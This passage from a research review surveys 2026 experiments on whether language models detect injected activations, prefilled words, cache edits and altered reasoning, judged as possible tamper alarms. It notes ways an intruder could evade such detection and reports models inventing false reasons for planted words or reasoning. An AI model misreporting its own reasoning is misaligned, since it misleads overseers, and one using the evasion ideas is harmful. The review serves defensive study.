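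Unlike a fixed average, a prediction changes with context. A comparator should ignore an injected granite vector if the model was about to discuss granite, and flag it otherwise. A detector that uses a fixed average would treat both cases alike. One could test the circuit by injecting the vector at the same strength in a conversation about granite and in one about something else. If the gates blocked the "No" equally in both, the circuit would be detecting anomalies without using a prediction.

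An anomaly detector might be good enough for an operator, but it would be easier to evade. An intruder would only need to find a vector that the carriers barely respond to, rather than copy the model's predictions. The results for "monuments" show that such vectors exist.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

In the bread experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen seemed to detect nothing when they asked it a plain question. Its average probability of saying "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document that explained how the cache carries earlier states forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability after an injection rose to the 39.9% given earlier.

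Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64. Injected and clean runs began to differ at about layer 48, and the difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers then reduced that probability sharply. People can likewise correct for a tilted line without being able to report the tilt. Gates like those in Gemma might explain the drop, but they haven't tested this.

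Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than describing the injection accurately. The vague question gave 68–84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best result came with a long passage of meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An operator who relied on such questions would have to retest the wording for every model.

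The researchers also told Qwen, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept. With the informative document, accuracy was 84% under this false story and 70% under the true one. Qwen detected that something had happened, but its answers followed whatever cause the question suggested, so they gave the wrong source under the false story.

Part of the effect may be general uncertainty. In control tests, injection hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. General uncertainty can't explain all of the effect, because the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. In the best condition, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, though it never identified "bread".

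A model can fail to report an injected state even when the information is present in its activations, and a better prompt doesn't always help. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain state that changed a model's behaviour. The state could be read from the activations where the answer formed, and the model could learn to name it without error. But no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

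### How the position of an injection reaches the report

Yes-or-no answers are easy to bias, so some researchers ask the model where they made the change. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed three open-weight models ten labelled tokens and added a vector at one of the tokens or at none. Each model had to answer with a label or "none", and the researchers scored its most probable answer without using a second model as judge.

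On average, the models found the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. They wrongly named a position in about 11%, 12% and 37% of clean trials. Zou and colleagues selected the concepts that each model located best, so performance on ordinary concepts would be lower. When the researchers put the concept words into the text without injecting anything, the models rarely picked them out, so the presence of a concept alone doesn't explain the result.

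The researchers then copied the outputs of attention heads from one run into another. In each model, they found 32 middle-layer heads, about 3–4% of the total, that influence whether the model reports a position at all, which they call gate heads. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which position the model names. In one test, the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. Restoring the gate heads to their clean values suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position.

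As in Gemma, whether the model reports an injection and what it says about it depend on partly separate mechanisms. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head was critical, but their task didn't require the model to locate a change at one earlier token. The model can do that only through attention.

Zou and colleagues also explain why the models locate some concepts better than others. If an injection changes an earlier token's key by Δk, the score for its match with the query q changes by roughly

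Δs = (Δk · q) / √d

where d is the length of the key. A large change at right angles to the query therefore has no effect on the score. For the concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the others, but the query picked it up 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. So the direction of the change mattered more than its size. An intruder who could study a copy of the model could look for strong vectors that these heads read badly.

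Finding the right position may be less impressive than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find the altered sentence from the activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of the initial training on text, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

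Even in a network with random weights, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The structure of a transformer is therefore enough to carry a trace of the injection forward, and a model that learns to read this trace doesn't need any general ability to inspect itself. The injections were also very strong, at four times the usual size of the activations. When injections of the same strength were made a few layers higher, the trained model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

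OLMo learned to locate the change without preference training, which Macar and colleagues found necessary for detection. But Rubin and colleagues asked which sentence had changed, so their task did not require the model to detect whether anything had changed.

Their result also suggests that operators might detect tampering better by reading the activations than by asking the model. But the probe learned from 288 labelled examples of the same kind of tampering, and an operator wouldn't normally have examples of an unknown attack.

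### Newer models

Lindsey found that the most capable Claude models did best, so newer models might do better, although capability didn't predict performance well among the other models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report on when asked. When researchers injected the pattern for "lightning" while Claude was reading a question about injected thoughts, Claude named lightning, and the same happened with many other concepts. But they had chosen the patterns because they make Claude more likely to say the corresponding words later, so the experiment is better evidence that Claude can name such a pattern than that it can recognise one as foreign.

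Independent tests have been less encouraging. Ferrara (*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, 2026) found no earlier study that combined all the necessary controls, such as checking whether a second model could do as well from the visible output alone. Shiller (*LLM Introspection*, 2026) repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to companies that don't give outsiders access to the activations, so Shiller argues that researchers inside those companies have to show that their models are different.

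## Tests of whether models know where a disturbance came from

A model that reports an injected thought about bread may have noticed something odd, named it and traced it to an injection. Each of these abilities can exist without the others. A model might notice an injection but wrongly guess that the word is "apple", or it might name bread but attribute it to the conversation. A tamper alarm needs to identify the source correctly because unusual states are common and mostly harmless, such as when users paste in garbled text, change the subject or ask for strange stories.

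### The shift towards "yes"

Lindsey found no sign that injection made Claude Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often in general. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for such a shift in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They added a concept vector while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and subtracted its logit for "NO" from its logit for "YES". Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, so this difference sets the odds between the two answers. Without an injection the difference was −3.96, which made "no" about 50 times as likely as "yes". The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the difference by 3.19. After correcting for the model's usual preference for "no", they could use this shift to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy.

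They then repeated the injections with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and the difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. The apparent detection was therefore just a general shift towards "yes". Even the strongest injection left the average difference below zero, so the model would usually still have answered "no".

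This result undermines the claim that Llama was introspecting, but the shift might still be useful to an operator. If a model suddenly becomes less sure that people can't breathe underwater, something has disturbed it. Checking for the shift would require a record of the model's normal logits in similar conversations, and it wouldn't identify the cause.

A general shift can't help a model choose between sentences, so Hahami and colleagues also showed Llama ten sentences and altered its activations on one of them. Llama picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In another test, they altered its activations on two sentences by different amounts and asked which change was stronger. Llama was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

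Both abilities depended on injecting at an early layer. When the researchers injected at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. But the correct answer emerged only gradually over the next 18 layers or so, and later injections left too few layers for this. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with much later injections, so an operator can't assume that different models will miss injections at the same layers.

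These tasks are good evidence that the model can use information about a disturbance. But they are less like an alarm than the scores suggest, because the model is told in the prompt that there is an injection. In the localisation task, the researchers prefilled the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought". Zou and colleagues' version, which allowed the answer "none", was closer to an alarm, but it produced false alarms. An intruder could also disturb every sentence equally, leaving the model with nothing to compare.

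### Whether injection only makes a model less certain

In *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan proposes a different explanation, that injection makes the model less certain of any answer. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. If an injection raises entropy, strong preferences for either answer should weaken. Suppose it halves the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit on every question. A question that starts at −8 moves to −4, which looks like a shift towards "yes", while one that starts at +8 moves to +4, towards "no". Both shifts could occur without the model registering the injection.

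Sridharan tested 14 open-weight models with 50 concepts. To separate the entropy explanation from a bias towards "yes", he reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" instead of "Is the Earth flat?" After an injection, several models, including Gemma-27B, shifted away from "yes" when asked if the Earth is round, as the explanation predicts. But Mistral-123B shifted towards "yes" on such questions, and Qwen-14B did so when asked whether a trial was a control with no injection. Across individual questions, though, the starting difference predicted much of the shift.

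The explanation also implies that checking only whether injection changes a model's answers to factual questions, as Lindsey did, can miss a shift that would change its answer to a question about injection. This can happen when the factual questions have very obvious answers. A rise of 3 logits from −10 takes the chance of "yes" from about 0.005% to 0.09%, a change too small to notice in 100 trials, but the same rise from −2 takes it from 12% to 73%.

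Sridharan's own comparison has a similar problem. He subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question, and the difference averaged only 0.013 logits across the models. But it ranged from −2.83 to +4.14 in individual models, and if he is right about entropy, questions with different starting points should shift by different amounts anyway. The average is therefore weak evidence about whether any particular model can detect an injection.

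His mismatch test is more convincing. He injected one concept, such as "masquerades", while asking whether the model had detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". No model answered "yes" significantly more often when the two concepts matched. He suggests that models name the right concept in the usual test because the injected vector is still active and makes that word more likely.

A researcher on the bread experiment replied under the essay that an active vector can't explain Qwen's success at picking concepts from a list, because the team had removed the vector by then. This reply answers the objection about naming well, but it is weaker against the objection about uncertainty, given the shifts the team found on confusing questions.

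Some evidence from larger models also counts against a pure entropy explanation. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens on trials in which a model denied detecting an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on clean trials. On factual questions whose answer was plainly no, injection lowered the ratio. If injection only weakened strong preferences, the ratio should have risen for both kinds of question.

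### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. When it named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when prompted only to "Name a word", so it seems to produce a default word when it can't identify the injected concept.

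When the researchers removed the vector once the prompt ended, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially after injections at later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came up to 43 words in. Qwen seems to detect a disturbance early and name the concept later, with help from the vector if it is still active.

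An operator doesn't need the model to name the injected concept correctly, as long as nobody acts on a wrong guess such as "apple". A worse problem appeared when the researchers changed the question: at many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

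Lederman and Mahowald still find evidence of detection, because at those better settings Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these false statements. This supports the claim that the ability exists, but it is less reassuring for an alarm, because an intruder can avoid the layers where the ability is clearest.

### Altered text or altered activations

The usual test has only clean and injected trials. On an injected trial, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are both true, so a correct report doesn't show which of them the model detected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) therefore adds trials that disturb the model through text alone, by starting the user's message with many lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi".

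When Gemma-3-27B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had, it raised no false alarms on clean trials. It reported an injection on 10.9% of the trials that had one and on 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive text. If an intruder altered one conversation in a thousand, and one in a hundred contained text like this, then at these rates Gemma would detect about 11 of the 100 altered conversations in a sample of 100,000 and raise about 485 false alarms over the strange text. Only about one alarm in 45 would be correct.

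The two-answer test is a little unfair to the models. Text that tells a model to obsess over sushi does put a thought there in some sense, and the model has no way to say how. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, for a manipulated prompt. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "activations altered" | Model answers "prompt manipulated" |
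|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Altered the activations | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported that something had happened on most injected trials, but split its answers almost evenly between the two explanations. The source still had some effect on its answers, since it answered "activations altered" more than twice as often after an injection as after the obsessive text. Results were no better with other wordings or models. Qwen-3-32B, for example, mostly answered that nothing had happened.

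The models' poor performance is odd, because they could have identified the obsessive text by reading the prompt, without any access to their own activations. They may have been bad at the task itself, in which case the test is weaker evidence about their ability to recognise an injection. The injections they detected best were also at very early layers, between 2 and 8, so the results may not apply to later layers.

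Lederman and Mahowald found some evidence that models don't treat every oddity as an injection. They replaced the model's "Ok" in the opening exchange with an irrelevant word, such as "Bread", and injected nothing. Neither Qwen nor Llama reported an injected thought, though a single irrelevant word is a much milder disturbance than a page about sushi.

An operator could partly make up for the models' weakness at identifying an anomaly's source by having separate software check the text. If the model reports an anomaly and the software finds the text ordinary, tampering becomes a more likely explanation.

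### Whether noticing an anomaly counts as introspection

Singh and colleagues count a report as introspection only if it depends on internal states that nobody could work out from the input and the model represents those states as its own. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, but it wouldn't represent anything about the model's thinking.

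Lederman and Mahowald argue for a lower standard, by which detecting an internal anomaly is a kind of introspection even if the model doesn't know what the anomaly is. They compare this with an influential 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Lederman and Mahowald take to mean that people can notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation of what it was. By that standard, a model that detects an injection and guesses "apple" is introspecting about as well as people often do.

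The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues say they are criticising a strong notion of it, and that even passing their three-answer test wouldn't establish it. A model could recognise the typical signature of an injection without representing its own states, or it could represent them without being able to identify what caused them.

For security, the crude rule would be acceptable if it flagged tampering but not strange prompts. Calling anomaly detection "introspection" wouldn't prevent any false alarms.

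### Injected concepts and visible objects

Models that accept images could also wrongly attribute an injected concept to the picture, much as people can mistake something they imagined for something they saw. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart reality monitoring. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in six vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and process them alongside text.

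On each trial, the model saw either a blank grey image or a picture of an object. It had to name the main object, say whether anyone had injected a thought, and name the thought. To count as a success, the model had to report an injection and name the right concept as a thought without also claiming to see it. The researchers injected most concepts only while the model wrote its answer, but also tried injecting them into the tokens that represent the image. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-27B:

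| Trial | Reports an injection | Succeeds | Reports the concept as seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injected during the answer, blank image | 44.7% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Same injection, unrelated object visible | 15.3% | 2.7% | – |
| Concept injected into the tokens of a blank image | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Random vector injected into the tokens of a blank image | 46.0% | – | 0% |

Gemma's 34.7% success rate on blank images is good evidence that it can identify some injections. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind, rather than asking about an injected thought, Gemma named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, so the vector wasn't simply making it output the word. None of the other five models clearly improved on this kind of baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3%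 of the concepts.

Gemma mostly lost this ability when the image showed an object. The researchers then replaced the model's internal states for a real image with those for a grey one. Doing this by layer 15 restored the success rate to about 33%, but doing it from layer 25 onwards did not. By then the image had already influenced the processing of the text, and in about 70% of trials Gemma reported the injected concept as something it saw. The effect varied between models, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B a visible object raised the success rate from 6.7% to 16%.

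Stronger injections didn't make their source more obvious. When shown a blank image, Gemma never reported seeing the injected concept at half the usual strength, but reported seeing it in 51% of trials at double strength. An intruder could use this to make the model describe something that wasn't there.

The wording of the question mattered as much as the image. The usual prompt stated that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, the success rate fell to 10%, and Gemma reported seeing the concept in 65% of trials. When the researchers asked about the injection before asking about the image, the success rate fell to zero. Another wording would be useless for an alarm, because it led Gemma to report an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects when nobody had injected anything. The thoughts it named were associations with the picture, such as "temptation"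 for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

In at least one of these failures, Gemma had the information but didn't use it in its answer. When the question about injection came first, the researchers restored the success rate to 38.7% by adding a vector that made Gemma more likely to report. With the usual prompt, however, the same vector raised the false alarm rate to 83%, so an operator couldn't leave it on as a general remedy.

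The image-token results are the most worrying for security. Gemma often detected meaningless noise there, but it treated a meaningful concept as part of the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also had it caption real photographs. When they injected a visual concept into the image tokens, 87% of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, compared with none without an injection. In ordinary use, nobody would be asking the model about injected thoughts, and these results suggest that asking wouldn't have revealed the injection.

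### What an outside observer could work out

A model's correct report of tampering doesn't show that it has inside knowledge if someone else could have made the same report from the same evidence. For example, a reader could have inferred tampering from the stray "amphitheaters" in Claude Opus 4.1's reply.

Psychologists have used outside observers as a control for decades. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, participants judged which words had influenced their answers, and outsiders guessed which words would have an influence. The two groups mostly agreed, but their judgments were mostly wrong. The participants seemed to explain their answers using the same common-sense theories as the outsiders.

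Singh and colleagues applied this idea to an experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences with labels calculated from the models' own activations. The models learned to predict the labels for new sentences, which suggested that they had access to their internal states. But simple classifiers given only the input predicted some of these labels at least as well. When the researchers broke the link between another set of labels and the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

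Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* alters one part of a model's computation on an ordinary test question, then asks the model whether anything changed. It uses three controls. The first is a matching sham run for each altered run, in which nothing changes. The second is a random disturbance, adjusted to affect the model's output as much as the real alteration does. The third is an observer, an unaltered copy of the model that answers the same questions about the altered run from the visible text alone.

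The adjustment for effect matters because a random vector usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful vector of the same length. Lindsey and Khezresmaeilzadeh et al. both matched their random vectors only for length. Their models didn't report most of the random vectors, but this doesn't establish that the models were responding to meaning, since the concept vectors may have caused more disruption.

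Ferrara tested eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion weights. In the largest set of trials, which used two of them, an altered run had a 50.07% chance of scoring higher for detection than its sham, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The models did respond to disturbance in general. Phi-4, for instance, reported a change in 58% of runs with a random disturbance but in 29.5% of runs with the targeted alteration. Simple classifiers could still detect the alteration from the activations of the two models Ferrara checked, with 95.8% and 75% accuracy.

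Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. An operator might therefore learn more from the model's confidence than from its answer, though the confidence scores in the two conditions overlapped considerably.

These results don't contradict Gemma's success with concept vectors, because Ferrara used smaller models and different alterations. The observer comparison also added little in this experiment. Ferrara ran only the weakest of three planned observers, and in the main trials it received only the test question, because the model hadn't answered yet. No model's reports clearly beat the sham runs, so there was no success to check against an observer, but a stronger observer will matter when a model does pass.

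If an observer reading the text detects tampering as well as the model does, the result does not support a claim that the model introspects. The observer's score is still useful for designing an alarm, because a separate program that can detect tampering from the text as well as the model can is the safer choice.

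## Experiments that replace a model's own words

Changing the words in a model's reply interferes with the loop through the text. Before the model reads a replacement word, it has already made a prediction that the word may contradict. Experiments that replace words are therefore the closest match to a comparator that anyone has yet measured in language models.

### An odd word in the reply

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in a random word as their answer, and in the next turn asked whether they had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

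A model could recognize that a prefilled word wasn't its own either by rereading the sentence and working out again what it would have said, or by consulting what it had computed before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey added a vector for the prefilled word while the model read the sentence, without changing the text. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often across 50 pairs of sentences and words. In Lindsey's examples, it also invented a reason for having thought of the word. For "bread", the reason was so bizarre that the model backed away from it.

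A vector for an unrelated word had less effect, so the interference hadn't simply confused the model. Adding the matching vector after the prefill, while the model read the question about it, didn't have a similar effect. The answer therefore depended on the model's state before the word appeared. Lindsey had altered the reference rather than the word, much as the altered copy of a command had made a woman mistake a push for her own movement.

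It is less clear what that earlier state contained. The vector might have made the sentence seem to be about bread, in which case a model that worked out its answer again would also have accepted the word. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, which counts against the crudest version of this possibility. The effect was strongest when the vector was added just over halfway up the layers. Adding it about two-thirds of the way up, at the layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts, had no effect, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

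### How certain a model is about its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition that don't depend on asking the model. A model that reads a text produces a probability distribution at every position, even where someone has already written the next token. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of these distributions:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. H is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. H is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

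Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and each then read all five sets of answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. One model's writing being easier to predict cannot explain this result, because the other models were more certain about their own writing than about that model's. Overall, G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy on its own text was a third to a quarter of its entropy on other text. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

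The gap comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Llama-3.1-70B showed no gap before that training. In OLMo-3 32B, training on example replies produced the gap only for text in the model's own turn. Preference training then extended it to the same text in the user's turn or with no chat formatting. Macar and colleagues had found that training on example replies wasn't enough to teach a model to detect injected vectors, so a model seems to acquire lower entropy on its own text more easily than the ability to detect those vectors.

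### From surprise to uncertainty

G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to surprise. The surprise of a token with probability p is S = −ln p, in nats. When a model samples its own tokens, the average of S is H, the entropy of its next-token distribution, so S − H measures how far a token's surprise exceeds that average.

They fixed a context, added one token chosen from the model's more or less likely options, and recorded how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The result was roughly a straight line:

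ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here *a* is the model's sensitivity to excess surprise, and β is the change that occurs even when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey found that *a* was about the same for a chat model in a chat, a chat model reading web text, and a base model (one without chat training) reading web text. β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat.

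Suppose, for illustration, that H starts at 1 nat, a is 0.2, and β is 0 for web text and −0.3 in a chat. The next entropy would then be:

| Probability of the added token | Surprise S | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 37% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 2.18 | 1.88 |

In a chat, an ordinary token makes the model more certain about what comes next, while a very improbable one nearly doubles its uncertainty. (G. and Lindsey measured the chat figure only where the reply begins, so it may not hold for every token of a long reply.)

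The model's activations also track surprise, meaning how badly the latest token fitted the model's prediction, and this signal affects what the model does next. When G. and Lindsey pushed the activations towards the pattern for high surprise, the model became less certain about the next token. Pushing them towards low surprise made it more certain. Pushing along the patterns that track entropy itself changed almost nothing.

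The comparator's error signal has the same role. In the comparator's terms, S is the size of the mismatch and H is the expected mismatch, so dividing by H does roughly what dividing by σ did for the woman's hand. This reading is an inference from the equation, as G. and Lindsey don't mention the comparator model. They do, however, describe chat training as the point when a model can start to treat its outputs as actions that shape its later inputs.

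Surprise alone would be a weak sign of tampering, because random sampling also produces improbable tokens and an intruder can keep surprise low by choosing words to which the model assigns high probability. Base models also respond to surprise, so the response doesn't require a model to treat any text as its own.

### A stored intention and how to falsify it

A model can also compare a whole reply with the one it was about to produce. G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open (for example, "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named a topic, such as haggis. Given the open prompt 50 times, the chat model settled on the same topic far more often than the base model did.

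They then started the reply to the open prompt with "Haggis is". In all eight subjects, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the request for haggis. The base model showed the reverse. The chat model had written these opening words itself when asked for haggis, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain its higher entropy.

Next, the experimenters told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply (a "prefill"). They asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and give a verdict on whether it had been prefilled. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

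To find out what the verdict depended on, G. and Lindsey altered the key-value cache after the model had finished its answer, just before it examined that answer. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could overwrite the keys and values for one user message with those for the other. This changed only the record of the user's message and left the answer and its own keys and values intact.

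In one direction, this caused false alarms. Llama answered the open prompt freely, and without the change it correctly reported no prefill. With the keys and values from the haggis prompt in place, it reported that someone had prefilled its answer. G. and Lindsey produced such false alarms in all 8 subjects, but that figure is somewhat generous because they counted a subject if the change worked at any of the moments they tried. Making the change from the first token of the reply worked in 5 of the 8.

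The change also hid real prefills. Llama had correctly reported that a reply beginning with "Haggis is" was prefilled. When G. and Lindsey swapped in the record of the haggis prompt, the probability of that verdict fell below 0.01 in four of the five topics they tested and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

Together, the two results show that the model's reference can be corrupted. The model compares its answer with a record, so whoever rewrites the record controls the outcome. The woman with the altered copy made the same two errors. An intruder who can write to the cache could insert words into a reply and then make the model claim them as its own. Recomputing the cache from the original text would remove the false record, but software outside the model has to do that.

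G. and Lindsey interpret the record as the model's intention, but it also contains the user's request. After the swap, a request for haggis is followed by an answer about some other food, which would make any reader suspicious. The experiment therefore doesn't separate a stored intention from a stored question. Lindsey's test with "bread" is better evidence of something like an intention, because the model could still read the original sentence correctly. An operator has the same problem under either interpretation.

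A change made after the answer was complete still reversed the verdict, so the model must make the comparison when it is about to report. G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into a part along the surprise and entropy patterns and a remainder. The part along those patterns alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. So one mechanism responds to each token as it arrives, and a different one compares the answer with the record when someone asks. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen similarly distinguished an automatic feeling of agency from a later judgement about who acted.

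G. and Lindsey did much of this work only on Llama-3.1-70B, with simple prompts. They don't know how either mechanism behaves in an agent, whose context mixes its own words with documents and tool output.

### Words swapped while the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested what models do when their words are replaced and nobody warns them or asks them about it. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli paired 100 factual questions with 101 replacements and ran them all on 19 open-weight models.

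Cetoli measured surprisal, which is S for each token the model chose, over the eight tokens after each swap. In all 19 models, surprisal was higher than in unaltered answers to the same questions, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Because the measurement excluded the swapped word itself, the rise means that the models' predictions of their own next words became less certain, as the relation between surprise and entropy predicts.

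Three of the 19 tested language models judged the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 62–97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, though some of these still contained the right answer. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1–46% of their replies. But they said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all judged replies, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its own.

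When models did explain the odd word, they usually gave an innocent but false reason. Gemma 3 27B claimed to have put "scarf" in deliberately, saying "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Both are clear cases of false ownership. Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to the wrong source, a typo in the user's question.

The models with the strongest internal reactions did not remark on the odd word most often. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprisal and remarked on the word in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, whose rise was a third as large, remarked on it in 46%.

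The 0.1% figure is weak evidence of what the models could have reported if asked, because they were answering a factual question and had no reason to discuss how their text was produced. The software also kept swapping words while the models tried to explain, so Qwen2.5-32B ended up writing "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The lack of warning is realistic, since a real intruder wouldn't usually give one, but replacing every "the" would be unusual.

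### Altered reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open-weight models could tell when their chains had been altered. The researchers altered half of the chains, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and told the models that this might have happened. The models mostly did slightly better than guessing, but often not by a statistically significant margin, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, the models performed at chance.

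Napa and colleagues also gave each model altered and unaltered chains of reasoning that another model had written. The models detected changes to these about as well as changes to their own. A model with a comparator should do better on its own reasoning, because that is the only reasoning for which it has a prediction to check against. The models detected few changes overall, and what they did detect therefore looks like the result of a general ability to spot something odd.

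Their test of whether models could locate a change supports the same conclusion. When the models were told that a change had been made and what kind it was, they found an inserted irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of exam questions. They almost never found a deleted or reworded step. In a further test, the researchers inserted a step that was on topic but didn't follow from the rest, and the models' accuracy at detecting changes fell well below chance.

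In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They began each model's reasoning with a planted instruction to itself to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein. Some versions gave a mild reason and others an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. Without the planted text, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. With an extreme reason, DeepSeek-R1 included it 26% of the time and the two Qwen models about 8%.

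When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models mostly invented a more acceptable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. They mentioned the extreme planted reason in 1% to 18% of replies, depending on the model, and the mild one in 14% to 71%. Hao and colleagues call this a failure to disclose. For detecting tampering, the disclosures are failures too, because a reply counted as a disclosure only if the model presented the planted reasoning as its own. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user.

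### Frontier models

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found better detection in some of the most capable models. They collected questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its response or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its words.

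Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported an insertion in unaltered text. As with injected vectors, the wording of the question made a large difference. With the most effective wording, the model detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

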